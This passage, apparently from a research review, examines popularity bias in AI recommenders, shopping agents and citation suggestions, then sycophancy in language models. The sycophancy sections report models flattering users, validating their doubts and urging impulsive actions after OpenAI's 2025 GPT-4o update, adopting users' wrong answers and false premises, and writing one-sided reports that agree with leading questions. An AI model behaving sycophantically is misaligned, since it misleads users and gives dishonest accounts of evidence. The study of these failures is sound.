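All these studies of songs and comments compare popularity with what people would have chosen or voted for on their own. *Navigating by the Stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) uses an outside standard. It compares the average Amazon star ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products in laboratories. Star ratings record buyers' opinions rather than sales, but shoppers use them in much the same way as sales figures.

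The average correlation between star ratings and test scores was only 0.18. Of two products, the one with more stars had the better test score 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Star ratings did not predict resale prices, and many averages were based on too few reviews to be reliable. Among products with equal test scores, expensive products and premium brands had more stars, which suggests that buyers were partly rating the brand's image.

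The journal published three replies. Simonson questioned whether objective performance matters as much as the comparison assumes, and Kozinets objected that the study covers only a small part of what people get from a product. Winer and Fader thought the low correlation was unsurprising and unimportant. De Langhe and colleagues answered that performance does matter to buyers, and their experiments had shown that people treat star ratings as a sign of it.

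Both sides are partly right, because buyers can observe some qualities better than others. The owner of a child's car seat knows whether the buckle is awkward and the cover washes well, and a thousand owners know this better than one laboratory. Hardly any of them know how the seat performs in a crash. Star ratings are therefore good evidence about the buckle but poor evidence about safety. Even if they correlate weakly with laboratory scores, they can still help someone choose between two seats that have both passed the crash test.

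### Citations and replication

Citations are the usual measure of a paper's popularity. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compares citations with the results of three large projects that repeated published experiments. The projects covered psychology, economics, and social science published in *Nature* and *Science*. They reproduced the original result in 39% of the psychology studies and in slightly over 60% of the others.

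Papers that failed the test had on average 153 more citations than those that passed. The failures did not change this gap, and only 12% of later citations to a failed paper mentioned that it had failed. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. If a leading journal accepts papers for being either very solid or very surprising, its surprising papers will tend to be less solid, and they will also attract more attention.

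This does not mean that a heavily cited paper is probably wrong, because the three projects repeated fewer than 150 studies, and citation counts are so unequal that a few famous papers can change an average a lot. A much larger study by Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) estimated how likely more than 14,000 psychology papers were to replicate, and found no relationship between those estimates and the papers' citations. The estimates came from a machine-learning model rather than repeated experiments, so they are less direct. Even so, the two studies together give little reason to treat citations as a sign that a result will replicate. Citations still help readers find the work that other researchers found useful or felt they had to discuss.

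### When a popular choice is a good bet

Suppose the council decides to close the street with a gate that ambulance crews can unlock, and one model outsells all the others. Whether its sales are a good guide to its quality depends first on what buyers knew when they bought it. In the Music Lab, people downloaded a song after hearing it, so the download count reflected what they thought of the song. A count of listens would have been a far worse guide, because people chose songs before hearing them, and Krumme and colleagues found almost no relationship between how attractive a song's title was and how often people downloaded the song after listening. First orders for a gate are like listens because the buyer has seen only a catalogue, so repeat orders from towns that have used the gate for a winter are better evidence of its quality.

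Popularity is also a better sign of quality when buyers could easily have found something else. Van de Rijt ran another version of the experiment with seven pairs, in which participants saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the participant had no choice. In this version, the weaker option kept its false lead in two of the seven pairs. It had about a sixth as many participants as the main version, but the result is easy to explain, because people can't correct a mistake if they never see the alternative. If the supplier's catalogue shows only its bestseller, next year's sales will be little evidence of whether the gate is any good.

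A supplier that has separate information about quality can use it in the ranking. In simulations based on the Music Lab, *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* tested a ranking that used the songs' quality while still showing listeners the download counts. In one of the two settings, the best song got about ten times as many downloads as the others. A supplier could use breakdown records in the same way for gates.

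Finally, the other buyers need to want roughly what the council wants. Gaeta and colleagues modelled up to three groups of users, each with a different ranking of the same ten items. The average quality that users got tended to fall as the number of groups rose, because one popularity ranking could not suit everyone. If most of the gates were sold to car parks, where a driver can wait half a minute for the barrier to open, the bestseller may open too slowly for an ambulance.

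## Popularity bias in AI recommendations and rankings

A language model can recommend something from memory, from a record of the user's past choices, or from web pages it fetches. Famous items have an advantage in each case, but for different reasons.

Suppose the council officer asks a chatbot for a gate that ambulance crews can unlock. If the model answers from memory, it can name only manufacturers that appeared in its training text, and it is more likely to name those that appeared often. If the officer adds a list of barriers the council has bought before, the model can suggest something similar, but the names still come from memory. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (Hu, 2025) found that the best models were much better at recognising which products people buy together than at matching products to individual users. A model that is poor at judging a user's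 taste may instead recommend what most people like.

Some systems also look up what other customers with similar histories bought. *RRCM* (2026) describes one such system and warns that it may keep retrieving the most common patterns, because popular items have the most records. The system did better on the most popular fifth of books than on the least popular fifth.

Web search gives lesser-known manufacturers a chance, although, as Monaco and colleagues found, a model's first query may already favour popular brands.

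Popularity bias means favouring well-known items more than their quality or fit justifies. Recommending the bestselling gate to a council isn't biased if that gate suits the council best. Researchers rarely know how well an item would have suited someone, so they usually measure something simpler.

### Measuring the bias

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers use "popularity bias" to mean at least three things: recommending items that are popular overall, recommending the same few items to everyone, and recommending items that are more popular than those the user normally chooses. A music service that recommends chart hits to listeners who normally choose chart hits could be biased in the first sense but not the third.

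Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, proposed a measure that takes the user's own taste as the standard:

log popularity difference = average log popularity of the recommended items − average log popularity of the items in the user's history

A positive result means that the recommendations are more popular than what the user usually chooses. Suppose that a film's popularity is the number of ratings it has received, and that a user has watched three films. Using logarithms to base 10, two possible lists of recommendations compare with that history like this:

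| | Ratings for each film | Plain average | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's history | 100; 1,000; 10,000 | 3,700 | 3.00 |
| List A | 1,000; 10,000; 10,000 | 7,000 | 3.67 |
| List B | 1,000; 1,000; 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.00 |

List A has a difference of 0.67, so its films typically have between four and five times as many ratings as those in the history. List B has a difference of 0. With plain averages, List B would look 73% less popular than the history, but only because one blockbuster dominates the history's average.

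List B also shows a weakness of the log popularity difference. This user watches both obscure films and blockbusters, but the list contains neither. Schirmer and colleagues criticise the measure for comparing only average popularity, which misses this mismatch, and propose comparing the whole distribution instead.

### Films, books and music

Lichtenberg and colleagues gave four language models the viewing histories of users of the film-rating site MovieLens and asked for ten recommendations each. They compared the results with two conventional recommenders that use collaborative filtering, which looks for patterns in many users' ratings. The log popularity difference, which measures how much more popular the recommended films are than those the user had watched, was 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.38 for Claude 2.1 and 0.63 for the less biased conventional system. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4's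 films typically had about 1.5 times as many ratings as those in the user's history, compared with 1.9 times for the conventional system. Only GPT-3.5, at 0.68, was more biased than that system.

That was surprising, because the models had been trained on so much text about famous films. But GPT-4 was also far less accurate than the conventional system. Its hit rate, the share of ten-film lists that included at least one film from a held-back part of the user's ratings, was 0.08, compared with 0.41. Low popularity bias is easier to achieve with bad recommendations. Most films in the catalogue are much more obscure than the ones people watch, so a few poor guesses can bring a list's average down. Films picked at random scored −4.02.

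Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on books and music as well as films. They measured popularity by the average number of users who had interacted with each recommended item. The table compares GPT-4 with the most accurate collaborative system and the most accurate content-based one, which matches features such as genre or author:

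| Average popularity of recommendations | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6 | 32 | 22 |
| Content-based | 7 | 135 | 127 |
| GPT-4 | 40 | 102 | 96 |
| Collaborative | 44 | 153 | 100 |
| Most popular items | 138 | 348 | 182 |

On books, GPT-4 looks much more biased toward popular titles than the content-based system but slightly less biased than the collaborative one, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions depending on which system they compared it with. On music and films, GPT-4 recommended less popular items than either system.

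The content-based system's more obscure books were also less well suited to users, with an accuracy score about half of GPT-4's. For films, GPT-4's accuracy score was well below the collaborative system's, even though GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage. Di Palma and colleagues cite a finding that it had memorised about 81% of a related MovieLens dataset.

For people with short histories, GPT-4's film recommendations were more popular than the collaborative system's (103 versus 65). That would make sense if the model relied on popularity when it knew little about the user, but judging from the published scores, this group had only 13 people. For music, the collaborative system's recommendations were more popular.

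The choice of catalogue also affects evaluation results. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) points out that Goodbooks-10k, a common test set, contains only the 10,000 most popular books from a larger collection. Even a random recommender would recommend well-known books from it.

Changing the prompt can also make recommendations less popular, but it can reduce accuracy. When Lichtenberg and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid mainstream blockbusters, its log popularity difference fell from 0.39 to −0.97, meaning that it recommended films much less popular than those the user usually watched, and its hit rate fell from 0.081 to 0.005. A milder instruction, to match the popularity of what the user had watched, lowered the difference only to 0.34 and the hit rate to 0.065. Part of the lost accuracy may be an artefact of the test, which counted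 a niche film as a miss if it was not in the MovieLens catalogue, even if the user would have liked it.

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that language models have less popularity bias than conventional recommenders. It also cites research that found a pronounced bias towards popular outlets when models recommended news. These findings can both be true because the studies cover different products and use different comparisons. The film and book experiments also tested models now several generations old.

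### "Best product" questions

When someone asks for the best family car, a model with web search can rank the cars using the pages it finds, what it learned in training, or both. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by giving GPT-4o extracts from web pages and asking for a ranking, then shuffling the extracts and asking again. Well-known brands, such as car makers, moved by an average of 2.3 places, while less famous names, such as family law firms in Toronto, moved by 4.2. A ranking that comes mostly from the model's memory of its training should depend less on the order of the extracts, so the result suggests that GPT-4o relied more on memory for famous names.

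In another test, the researchers swapped two names wherever they appeared in the extracts. If the model had ranked only on the evidence, the two should have traded places. Famous names moved 2.6 places on average and the others 4.6, barely more than shuffling produced, so this test adds little.

More direct evidence that the model used memory is that 16% of the names in the rankings did not appear in any extract. Among car brands, Toyota was missing from the extracts in 6% of the rankings that included it, compared with 58% for Cadillac and 73% for Infiniti. The model therefore added established brands from memory when the pages left them out, and not just the most famous brand, which the extracts nearly always mentioned. A new manufacturer cannot benefit in this way, because the model has nothing to remember about it.

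GPT-4o ranked less famous names much more steadily when Chen and colleagues told it to use only the extracts. Shuffling the extracts then moved these names by only 0.5 places. The council officer could add the same instruction to a question about gates, but it would not help a manufacturer that the search had missed.

### Suggested academic references

Language models also favour famous work when they suggest academic references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and checked the 69,557 they produced against three databases. Between 11% and 57% did not exist, depending on the model. The median citation count of the real ones ranged from 359 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to 1,133 for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. But Naser had asked for "influential" or "seminal" works, which partly amounts to asking for famous papers.

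Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison between models and people in *Citing Less Critically*. They took 1,746 papers from 2025 conferences on language technology and removed each sentence that cited other work. They then gave six models the surrounding sentences and asked for a replacement with the same number of references. The papers the models chose had between 1.3 and 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. The gap was widest in sentences that supported a claim. It was much smaller in sentences that disagreed with earlier work or contrasted with it, where two models chose papers with slightly fewer citations than people did.

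Some of the gap probably comes from the method. Liu and colleagues could count citations only for references they found in a database, and they found 87% of the human references but as few as 40% of a model's. If models garble the titles of obscure papers more often than those of famous ones, the comparison will leave out more of the obscure papers. The models also chose older papers, which have had longer to collect citations. However, *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models favoured more recent papers as well as highly cited ones.

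Human authors are not a neutral standard, because they cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, compared with at most 1.6% for the models. A model's reference list may lead a researcher to good work by strangers but miss a little-known paper that a colleague would have mentioned. A personal connection to a paper is not a test of its quality, and the replication studies give little reason to treat a high citation count as one.

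Filtering out invented references may strengthen the bias towards famous work. Naser found that 95.6% of works cited by at least three models were real. Keeping only those works would remove most fabrications, but models are most likely to agree on a paper that appears often in all of their training data.

### Shopping agents

A shopping agent is an AI system that chooses and buys products for its user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what influences these choices. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for a customer with no stated preferences. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, star ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. This randomization let them measure how each change affected how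 often an agent chose a product.

They then estimated a score *U* for every listing, with the chance of choosing it equal to

e^*U* / (the sum of e^*U* over all eight listings)

A change that adds *b* to a listing's score multiplies its odds by e^*b*. With GPT-4.1, doubling the number of reviews adds 0.51, which multiplies the odds by 1.67. A listing that the agent chose 10% of the time, or odds of 1 to 9, would then have a 16% chance. The published estimates give these results for other changes to the same listing:

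| New chance of a listing that started at 10% | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

The number of reviews is the closest measure of popularity here, and agents favoured products with more of them. This is partly sensible, because an average of 2,000 ratings is more reliable than an average of 20. Favouring products in higher rows is harder to defend, because position is unrelated to the product when the layout is random. Yet for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving up a row mattered more than doubling the reviews. In a real shop, where bestsellers often have the best positions, the two effects could add up.

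The "Overall Pick" badge was also meaningless in this experiment, but an agent could not have detected this. Real shops may base such a badge on sales, ratings or their own commercial interests. An agent that follows the badge is relying on the shop's judgement, which may not match the customer's.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to prioritise price as well made them respond less to the badge, but some of the position effect remained. It also remained when they received the products as a plain text list, so web page layout was not the only cause.

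When the researchers changed only the positions, the agents concentrated their purchases of some products on a few brands. Two of the eight staplers got no purchases from any agent. The agents' choices also differed, with Claude Sonnet 4 choosing one Fitbit watch 45% of the time while the other two chose it about 25% of the time. Allouah and colleagues did not test people on the same pages, so the experiment can't show whether agents concentrate purchases more than human shoppers do. Newer models have since replaced all three and may have different preferences.

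### Writing to be picked

Sellers have long adapted their pages to rank well in search engines, and many now do the same for AI systems, a practice called generative engine optimisation. They may write product descriptions that directly answer likely questions, keep pages up to date, and seek coverage on the sites that AI systems cite. Chen and colleagues found that in electronics comparisons, between 59% and 86% of the sources that AI systems cited were independent media and review sites. For both electronics and cars, three AI systems cited newer pages than Google returned. A seller could reasonably conclude that fresh coverage by reviewers is worth paying for, although these figures don't prove that being new makes a page more likely to be cited.

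Allouah and colleagues showed a second AI model the shop page and each product's share of purchases, then asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The rewriting made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the cases, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points.

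Some rewriting helps buyers. If a gate has a lock that ambulance crews can open, the seller should say so clearly. But the phone cover itself did not change, so its extra sales reflected better wording rather than better quality. If every seller rewrote their descriptions, they could not all gain share, and the advantage would go to whoever was best at writing for the agents.

Promotion aimed at AI systems weakens the link between how often a product is mentioned and how good it is. A mention is useful evidence of quality when someone has tried the product and chosen to write about it, but much weaker evidence when a seller has produced or paid for the text so that an AI system will repeat it. Paying a vendor to spread a fabricated topic is an extreme case, but even honest promotion makes the number of mentions depend more on marketing budgets. An AI system that treats mentions as votes therefore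 favors the sellers with the largest budgets.

### The feedback loop

Recommendations can also create the popularity that later recommendations rely on. If chatbots keep recommending one gate, more councils may buy it and write about it. Their reviews and articles can then turn up in later searches and in the text developers use to train the next model. The gate's lead could grow even if the gate itself doesn't improve.

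How far a popular brand's share grows depends on how people who don't follow chatbots choose what to write about. Suppose that 60% of what people write about gates mentions one brand, and that chatbots always recommend it. If a tenth of new writers follow the chatbots and the rest still judge for themselves, the brand's share of new text rises to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100% = 64%, and independent judgement keeps it there. If the other nine-tenths instead mention the brand as often as the latest text does, nobody is judging independently, and its share rises from 60% to 64%, then 67.6%, and keeps climbing towards 100%.

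This is only a model, and so are the simulated markets in which early luck decides which item wins. Lichtenberg and colleagues describe the same cycle in conventional recommenders, where popular items get more exposure, which produces more data about them and leads to even more recommendations. But they say they did not model or measure change over time. Liu and colleagues warn that AI-written citations could entrench already famous papers, but they compared choices at only one point in time.

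Researchers have observed separate parts of the loop. Models favour well-known brands and highly cited papers, and experiments show that people can be more likely to choose something when they see that it is popular. None of these studies followed the same products from an AI recommendation to extra sales, then to extra mentions, and then to a later model's recommendations. A study could do so by recommending some equally good products at random and tracking how often people, and later models, mention them.

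A model update could also break the loop. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash substantially changed which products it bought in the same shop, and switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A brand that one version favours may therefore lose its lead with the next, before extra sales have produced much new text about it.

### Reducing the bias

Prompts are the cheapest correction, but the instruction to avoid blockbusters shows how much accuracy they can cost. Other methods try to distinguish a user's taste from the general pull of popularity. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, propose one called NPRec:

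1. A language model reads users' histories and writes short descriptions of recurring tastes, called guidelines.
2. A separate model scores how well each guideline fits a particular user and item, taking the item's popularity into account.
3. It calculates a second score with the information about the user and the item blanked out, so that only popularity remains.
4. NPRec subtracts the second score, multiplied by a chosen strength, from the first.
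5. The language model makes its recommendation using the guidelines with the highest remaining scores.

Suppose the guideline "likes big-budget adventures" scores 0.8 for a user and a blockbuster, and still scores 0.7 with the user and film blanked out. The blockbuster's popularity then explains most of the match, and subtracting the second score at a strength of 1 leaves only 0.1. A guideline about slow family dramas that scores 0.6 and then 0.1 would be left with 0.5 and rank higher.

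Li and colleagues tested the method with lists of 20 items, two of which the user had chosen, so picking at random would put a correct item first 10% of the time. The table shows their results for films. The language-model methods all use Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 4B, while IPS and DICE are corrections for conventional recommenders.

| Method | Correct film first | Average log popularity of first choice |
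|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 13.6% | not given |
| D²LR | 19.1% | 2.98 |
| SPRec | 18.9% | 3.39 |
| NPRec | 20.2% | 3.49 |
| IPS | 9.8% | 3.15 |
| DICE | 34.0% | 4.56 |

IPS, which gives rare items more weight, recommended fairly obscure films but did no better than chance. DICE was much more accurate, and the films it recommended were far more popular. D²LR, which trains a language model to give less common words more weight, reduced the popularity of its recommendations more than NPRec did and was only about one point less accurate.

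NPRec improved accuracy. With GPT-3.5, removing the subtraction step lowered the share of correct films ranked in the top two from 34.7% to 25.3%, although the difference was only one or two points for books and CDs. This suggests that popularity had been obscuring useful information about users' taste in films. But the popularity comparison didn't include the same model with a plain prompt, so it doesn't show how much bias NPRec removed. The model also chose from only 20 items, which is much easier than choosing from a whole catalogue.

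Correcting popularity bias can have drawbacks other than lower accuracy. Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, studied explanations such as "You would have seen a different film if you had not watched these two." They used a language model to remove films that seemed out of character from a user's history before a conventional recommender produced its explanation. The films in the explanations were then slightly closer in popularity to those the user usually watched, but the system found no explanation in 21.2% of cases, up from 14.6%.

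Some people like hits, so making every list more obscure would also be a mistake. Schirmer and colleagues designed a method called SPREE that can shift recommendations toward either more or less popular items. It finds a pattern in a recommender's internal calculations that corresponds to popularity, then strengthens or weakens it according to an estimate of how far the system misjudges each user. They report that this brought recommendations closer to users' own tastes on several datasets while preserving their quality. SPREE requires access to the recommender's internal workings, so a service's operator could use it, but the council officer asking a commercial chatbot about gates could not.

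## Sycophancy: leaning towards the person who asks

An AI system can also favour a view because the person asking holds it. A good answer should often change with what the user says, so a shift towards the user's view is sycophancy only when no evidence justifies it.

The owner of the corner shop, who fears that the closure will ruin the business, might ask for a summary of the 100 comments. Opening the reply with some sympathy would be polite, and adding detail about deliveries would be personalisation. If the owner mentions that vans can't reach the back of the shop, a system judging how the closure would affect local trade should use that fact. But a summary that quoted six opponents and one supporter would be sycophantic, even if every quotation was genuine. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models sycophancy as this kind of selection, which can mislead even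 a perfectly rational reader who takes the examples for a fair sample.

The owner's opinion should have no effect on a summary of what residents said, because the owner's message isn't one of the comments. It could reasonably have some effect on an answer about ambulance delays, because someone who watches the street every day may know something about its traffic. The opinion is weak evidence, and it's hard to decide how much it should count.

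### Comparing a model with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use it to check how a model handles a user's opinion. For a prediction X and a piece of evidence E, the rule is

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

The researchers ask the model for the quantities on the right, calculate the probability these imply, and compare it with the probability the model gives when asked directly. This tests whether the model is consistent with itself, not whether it is right, so it works on moral questions and others with no agreed answer.

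Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that closing a street would delay ambulances. It then learns that the street is on the route to the hospital. It estimates that 80% of the streets whose closure causes delays are on such a route, compared with 40% of other streets. By Bayes' rule, its estimate of the chance of delays should rise to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.28), or 46%.

Atwell and colleagues ask for the new estimate three times, with no opinion in the prompt, with a third person's opinion, and with the user's. They measure each change in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Invented results for the street might look like this:

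| Opinion in the prompt | Model's estimate | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| "Maria believes there will be delays" | 55% | 0.20 |
| "I believe there will be delays" | 70% | 0.85 |

Neither Maria nor the user gives a reason, so the difference of 0.65 between them is the part that depends on who is asking. The user's opinion also moves the estimate from 4 points above the Bayesian answer to 24 points above it. If the model had started at 35%, a push from the user could have brought it closer to 46%, but only by luck. Atwell and colleagues found that in most of their models, a user's opinion reduced the error when the model had reacted too little to the evidence.

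Six models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. Replacing a third person's opinion with the user's shifted the log odds by 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.075 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.163 for Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B. Starting from 50%, those shifts would raise an estimate to about 52% for the first two models and 76% for the third. A third person's opinion alone shifted GPT-4o-mini's log odds by 0.323, so most of its total shift did not depend on the opinion being the user's.

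Newer models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim. The models accepted the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer.

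Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's claim had about the same effect in both cases. The researchers conclude that this kind of sycophancy comes largely from giving too much weight to claims in the prompt, whoever makes them. This is some evidence against the idea that models agree in order to please whoever is reading. It doesn't show whether training for approval created the habit, which could persist even when there is no approval to gain.

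### Separating sycophancy from majority-view bias

A researcher can separate the two biases by changing one thing at a time. They can measure sycophancy by varying only the user's stated view, and majority-view bias by varying only the share of sources that hold each view.

Suppose three systems summarise the same 100 comments for three users. One user states no view, one supports the closure and one opposes it. The table gives the share of each summary that goes to supporters of the closure, whose proportional share is 60%:

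| System | No stated view | User supports closure | User opposes closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-view bias only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Sycophancy only | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Some of each | 70% | 80% | 60% |

All three systems give the supporter the same summary. When the user shares the majority view among the sources, the two biases push in the same direction, so a researcher can't distinguish them by looking at the result. When the user opposes that view, the biases push in opposite directions, and the system with some of each gives supporters exactly 60%. A researcher who tested that system only with opponents would conclude that it was fair.

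To measure majority-view bias directly, the researcher would keep the user's view unstated and swap the numbers, so that 30 residents support the closure and 60 oppose it. A system that favours the majority among the comments would now give extra space to opponents. A purely sycophantic system would still give each side space in proportion to its numbers, because the user has stated no view to follow. A system that still gave extra space to supporters would be favouring closure itself, regardless of who held that view.

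The user's message may contain several cues that need separate tests. "I own the corner shop" states an identity, "I oppose the closure" states an opinion, and "this disastrous closure" is loaded wording. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates identity from opinion, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separately tests contested terms, political premises and information about the user. The distinction matters because a shopkeeper may need different practical details, but loaded wording is no reason to change the response.

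### How training rewards agreement

Preference training is the usual explanation for sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that human raters, and the models trained to predict their ratings, tended to rate answers higher when they matched the user's views. Both sometimes rated a convincing sycophantic answer above a correct one.

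A slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the model. If raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good, the standard method gives that answer a reward that is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.20/β), where a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original. With a β of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 88% of the time. Real training only approximates this result.

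On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after users rated it well in trials comparing versions. User ratings therefore contributed both to the sycophancy and to the decision to release the model. This is the company's own account of one update, and it doesn't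 show how much each change contributed.

Sycophancy in personal advice is widespread. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If people had affirmed 40 out of 100 actions, the models would have affirmed about 60. That result concerns people who describe their own behaviour and ask what others think of it. Summarising other people's comments is a different task, because the model is reporting what documents say, not judging the user's conduct.

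### Leading questions in AI search

A search query can reveal what the user believes without stating an opinion. For *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, Li and Sinnamon (2024) put 48 real queries to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity every day for a week in June 2023. The queries covered climate change, vaccination, alternative energy and trust in the media. They scored the tone of queries and answers from −1 to +1 and found a correlation of 0.46 between the two, so negative queries tended to get negative answers. About 81% of the answers from Bing Chat and Perplexity supported the viewpoint in the query.

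Much of that agreement may have been appropriate. A query such as "vaccination benefits" calls for positive information, and many of the viewpoints were correct. The two systems mostly opposed users who were wrong or one-sided, as with "climate change is not caused by humans". These are also very early versions of the products.

False premises are a better test, because an answer that accepts one is inaccurate. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote multiple-choice questions about BBC News stories in February 2026 and altered a detail in some of them. One story described the nine people killed in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked about the six survivors, and one option repeated the story's description of the dead. Every altered question also had an option for insufficient information.

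On ordinary questions, the four chatbots in this test were right between 88% and 96% of the time. On altered questions, they did much worse:

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | about 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and scored barely above the 17% expected from guessing. Claude often noticed the false premise but still chose a wrong option. xAI's Grok often found the right answer without mentioning the false premise.

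Suzgun and colleagues call this sycophancy at the level of retrieval. On their account, a chatbot accepts the user's version of events and then looks for information that fits it. Carelessness may also explain some of the errors. A model that found the right article and matched its words to the options would also have chosen the description of the avalanche's victims, without deferring to anyone. The study concerns mistaken facts, so it can't show how the same systems would treat a user's opinion.

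*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested how three models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, responded when told outright that the user believed a wrong answer. The questions came from real search queries. All three models sometimes adopted the user's mistake. Letting them reason first did not reliably prevent this. With reasoning on, 56.1% of Qwen's previously uncertain answers changed to the wrong answer the user suggested, as did 39.8% of Doubao's.

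Small changes in how users word an opinion also affect how sycophantic a model is. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions and found that users' opinions influenced all of them, whatever their size. The effect was strongest when the user presented a view as shared with the model, as in "we think", and weakest when the user attributed it to another AI. A test that uses only one phrase, such as "I think the answer is X", may therefore misjudge how sycophantic a model is in ordinary use.

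### One-sided reports on debated questions

Research agents write long reports, so they have room to cover both sides of a debate. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 168 leading questions on disputed subjects, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model labelled each statement in an answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the view in the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one supporting and one opposing statement.

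The results are from August 2025. An answer counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and its language was also strongly confident.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Average statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 142 |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 53 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 30 |
| GPT-5 with ordinary web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 35 |
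| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 24 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 37 |

The test is lenient, since a single opposing statement was enough to pass. It also favours long answers, which have more chances to include one. GPT-5's deep research reports were by far the longest, yet more than half gave only one side.

In one example, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 deep research why people should ban bottled water, and then why they should not. Each time, it wrote a mainly one-sided report that agreed with the question. Asking opposite questions is a good way to look for sycophancy, because a system with a fixed bias would favour the same side in both answers.

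The percentages are harder to interpret. "Why should we ban bottled water?" is a request for reasons in favour, and someone preparing for a debate may want only those. The researchers did not ask neutral versions, such as "Should we ban bottled water?", so there is no baseline for how one-sided the answers would have been without the leading wording. A leading question can also change which pages the system retrieves. If an agent finds ten pages in favour of a ban and summarises them accurately, the search made the answer one-sided, not the summarising. If most pages on a subject favour one side, majority-view bias could also produce a one-sided answer, whatever the user seemed to think.

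An audit could separate the effects of retrieval and writing by asking a neutral question and two opposite leading ones, then saving the pages from each search. Giving the model the same pages with all three questions would show how much of the difference came from the writing, and letting it search again for each question would show how much came from retrieval.

### The same evidence for different users

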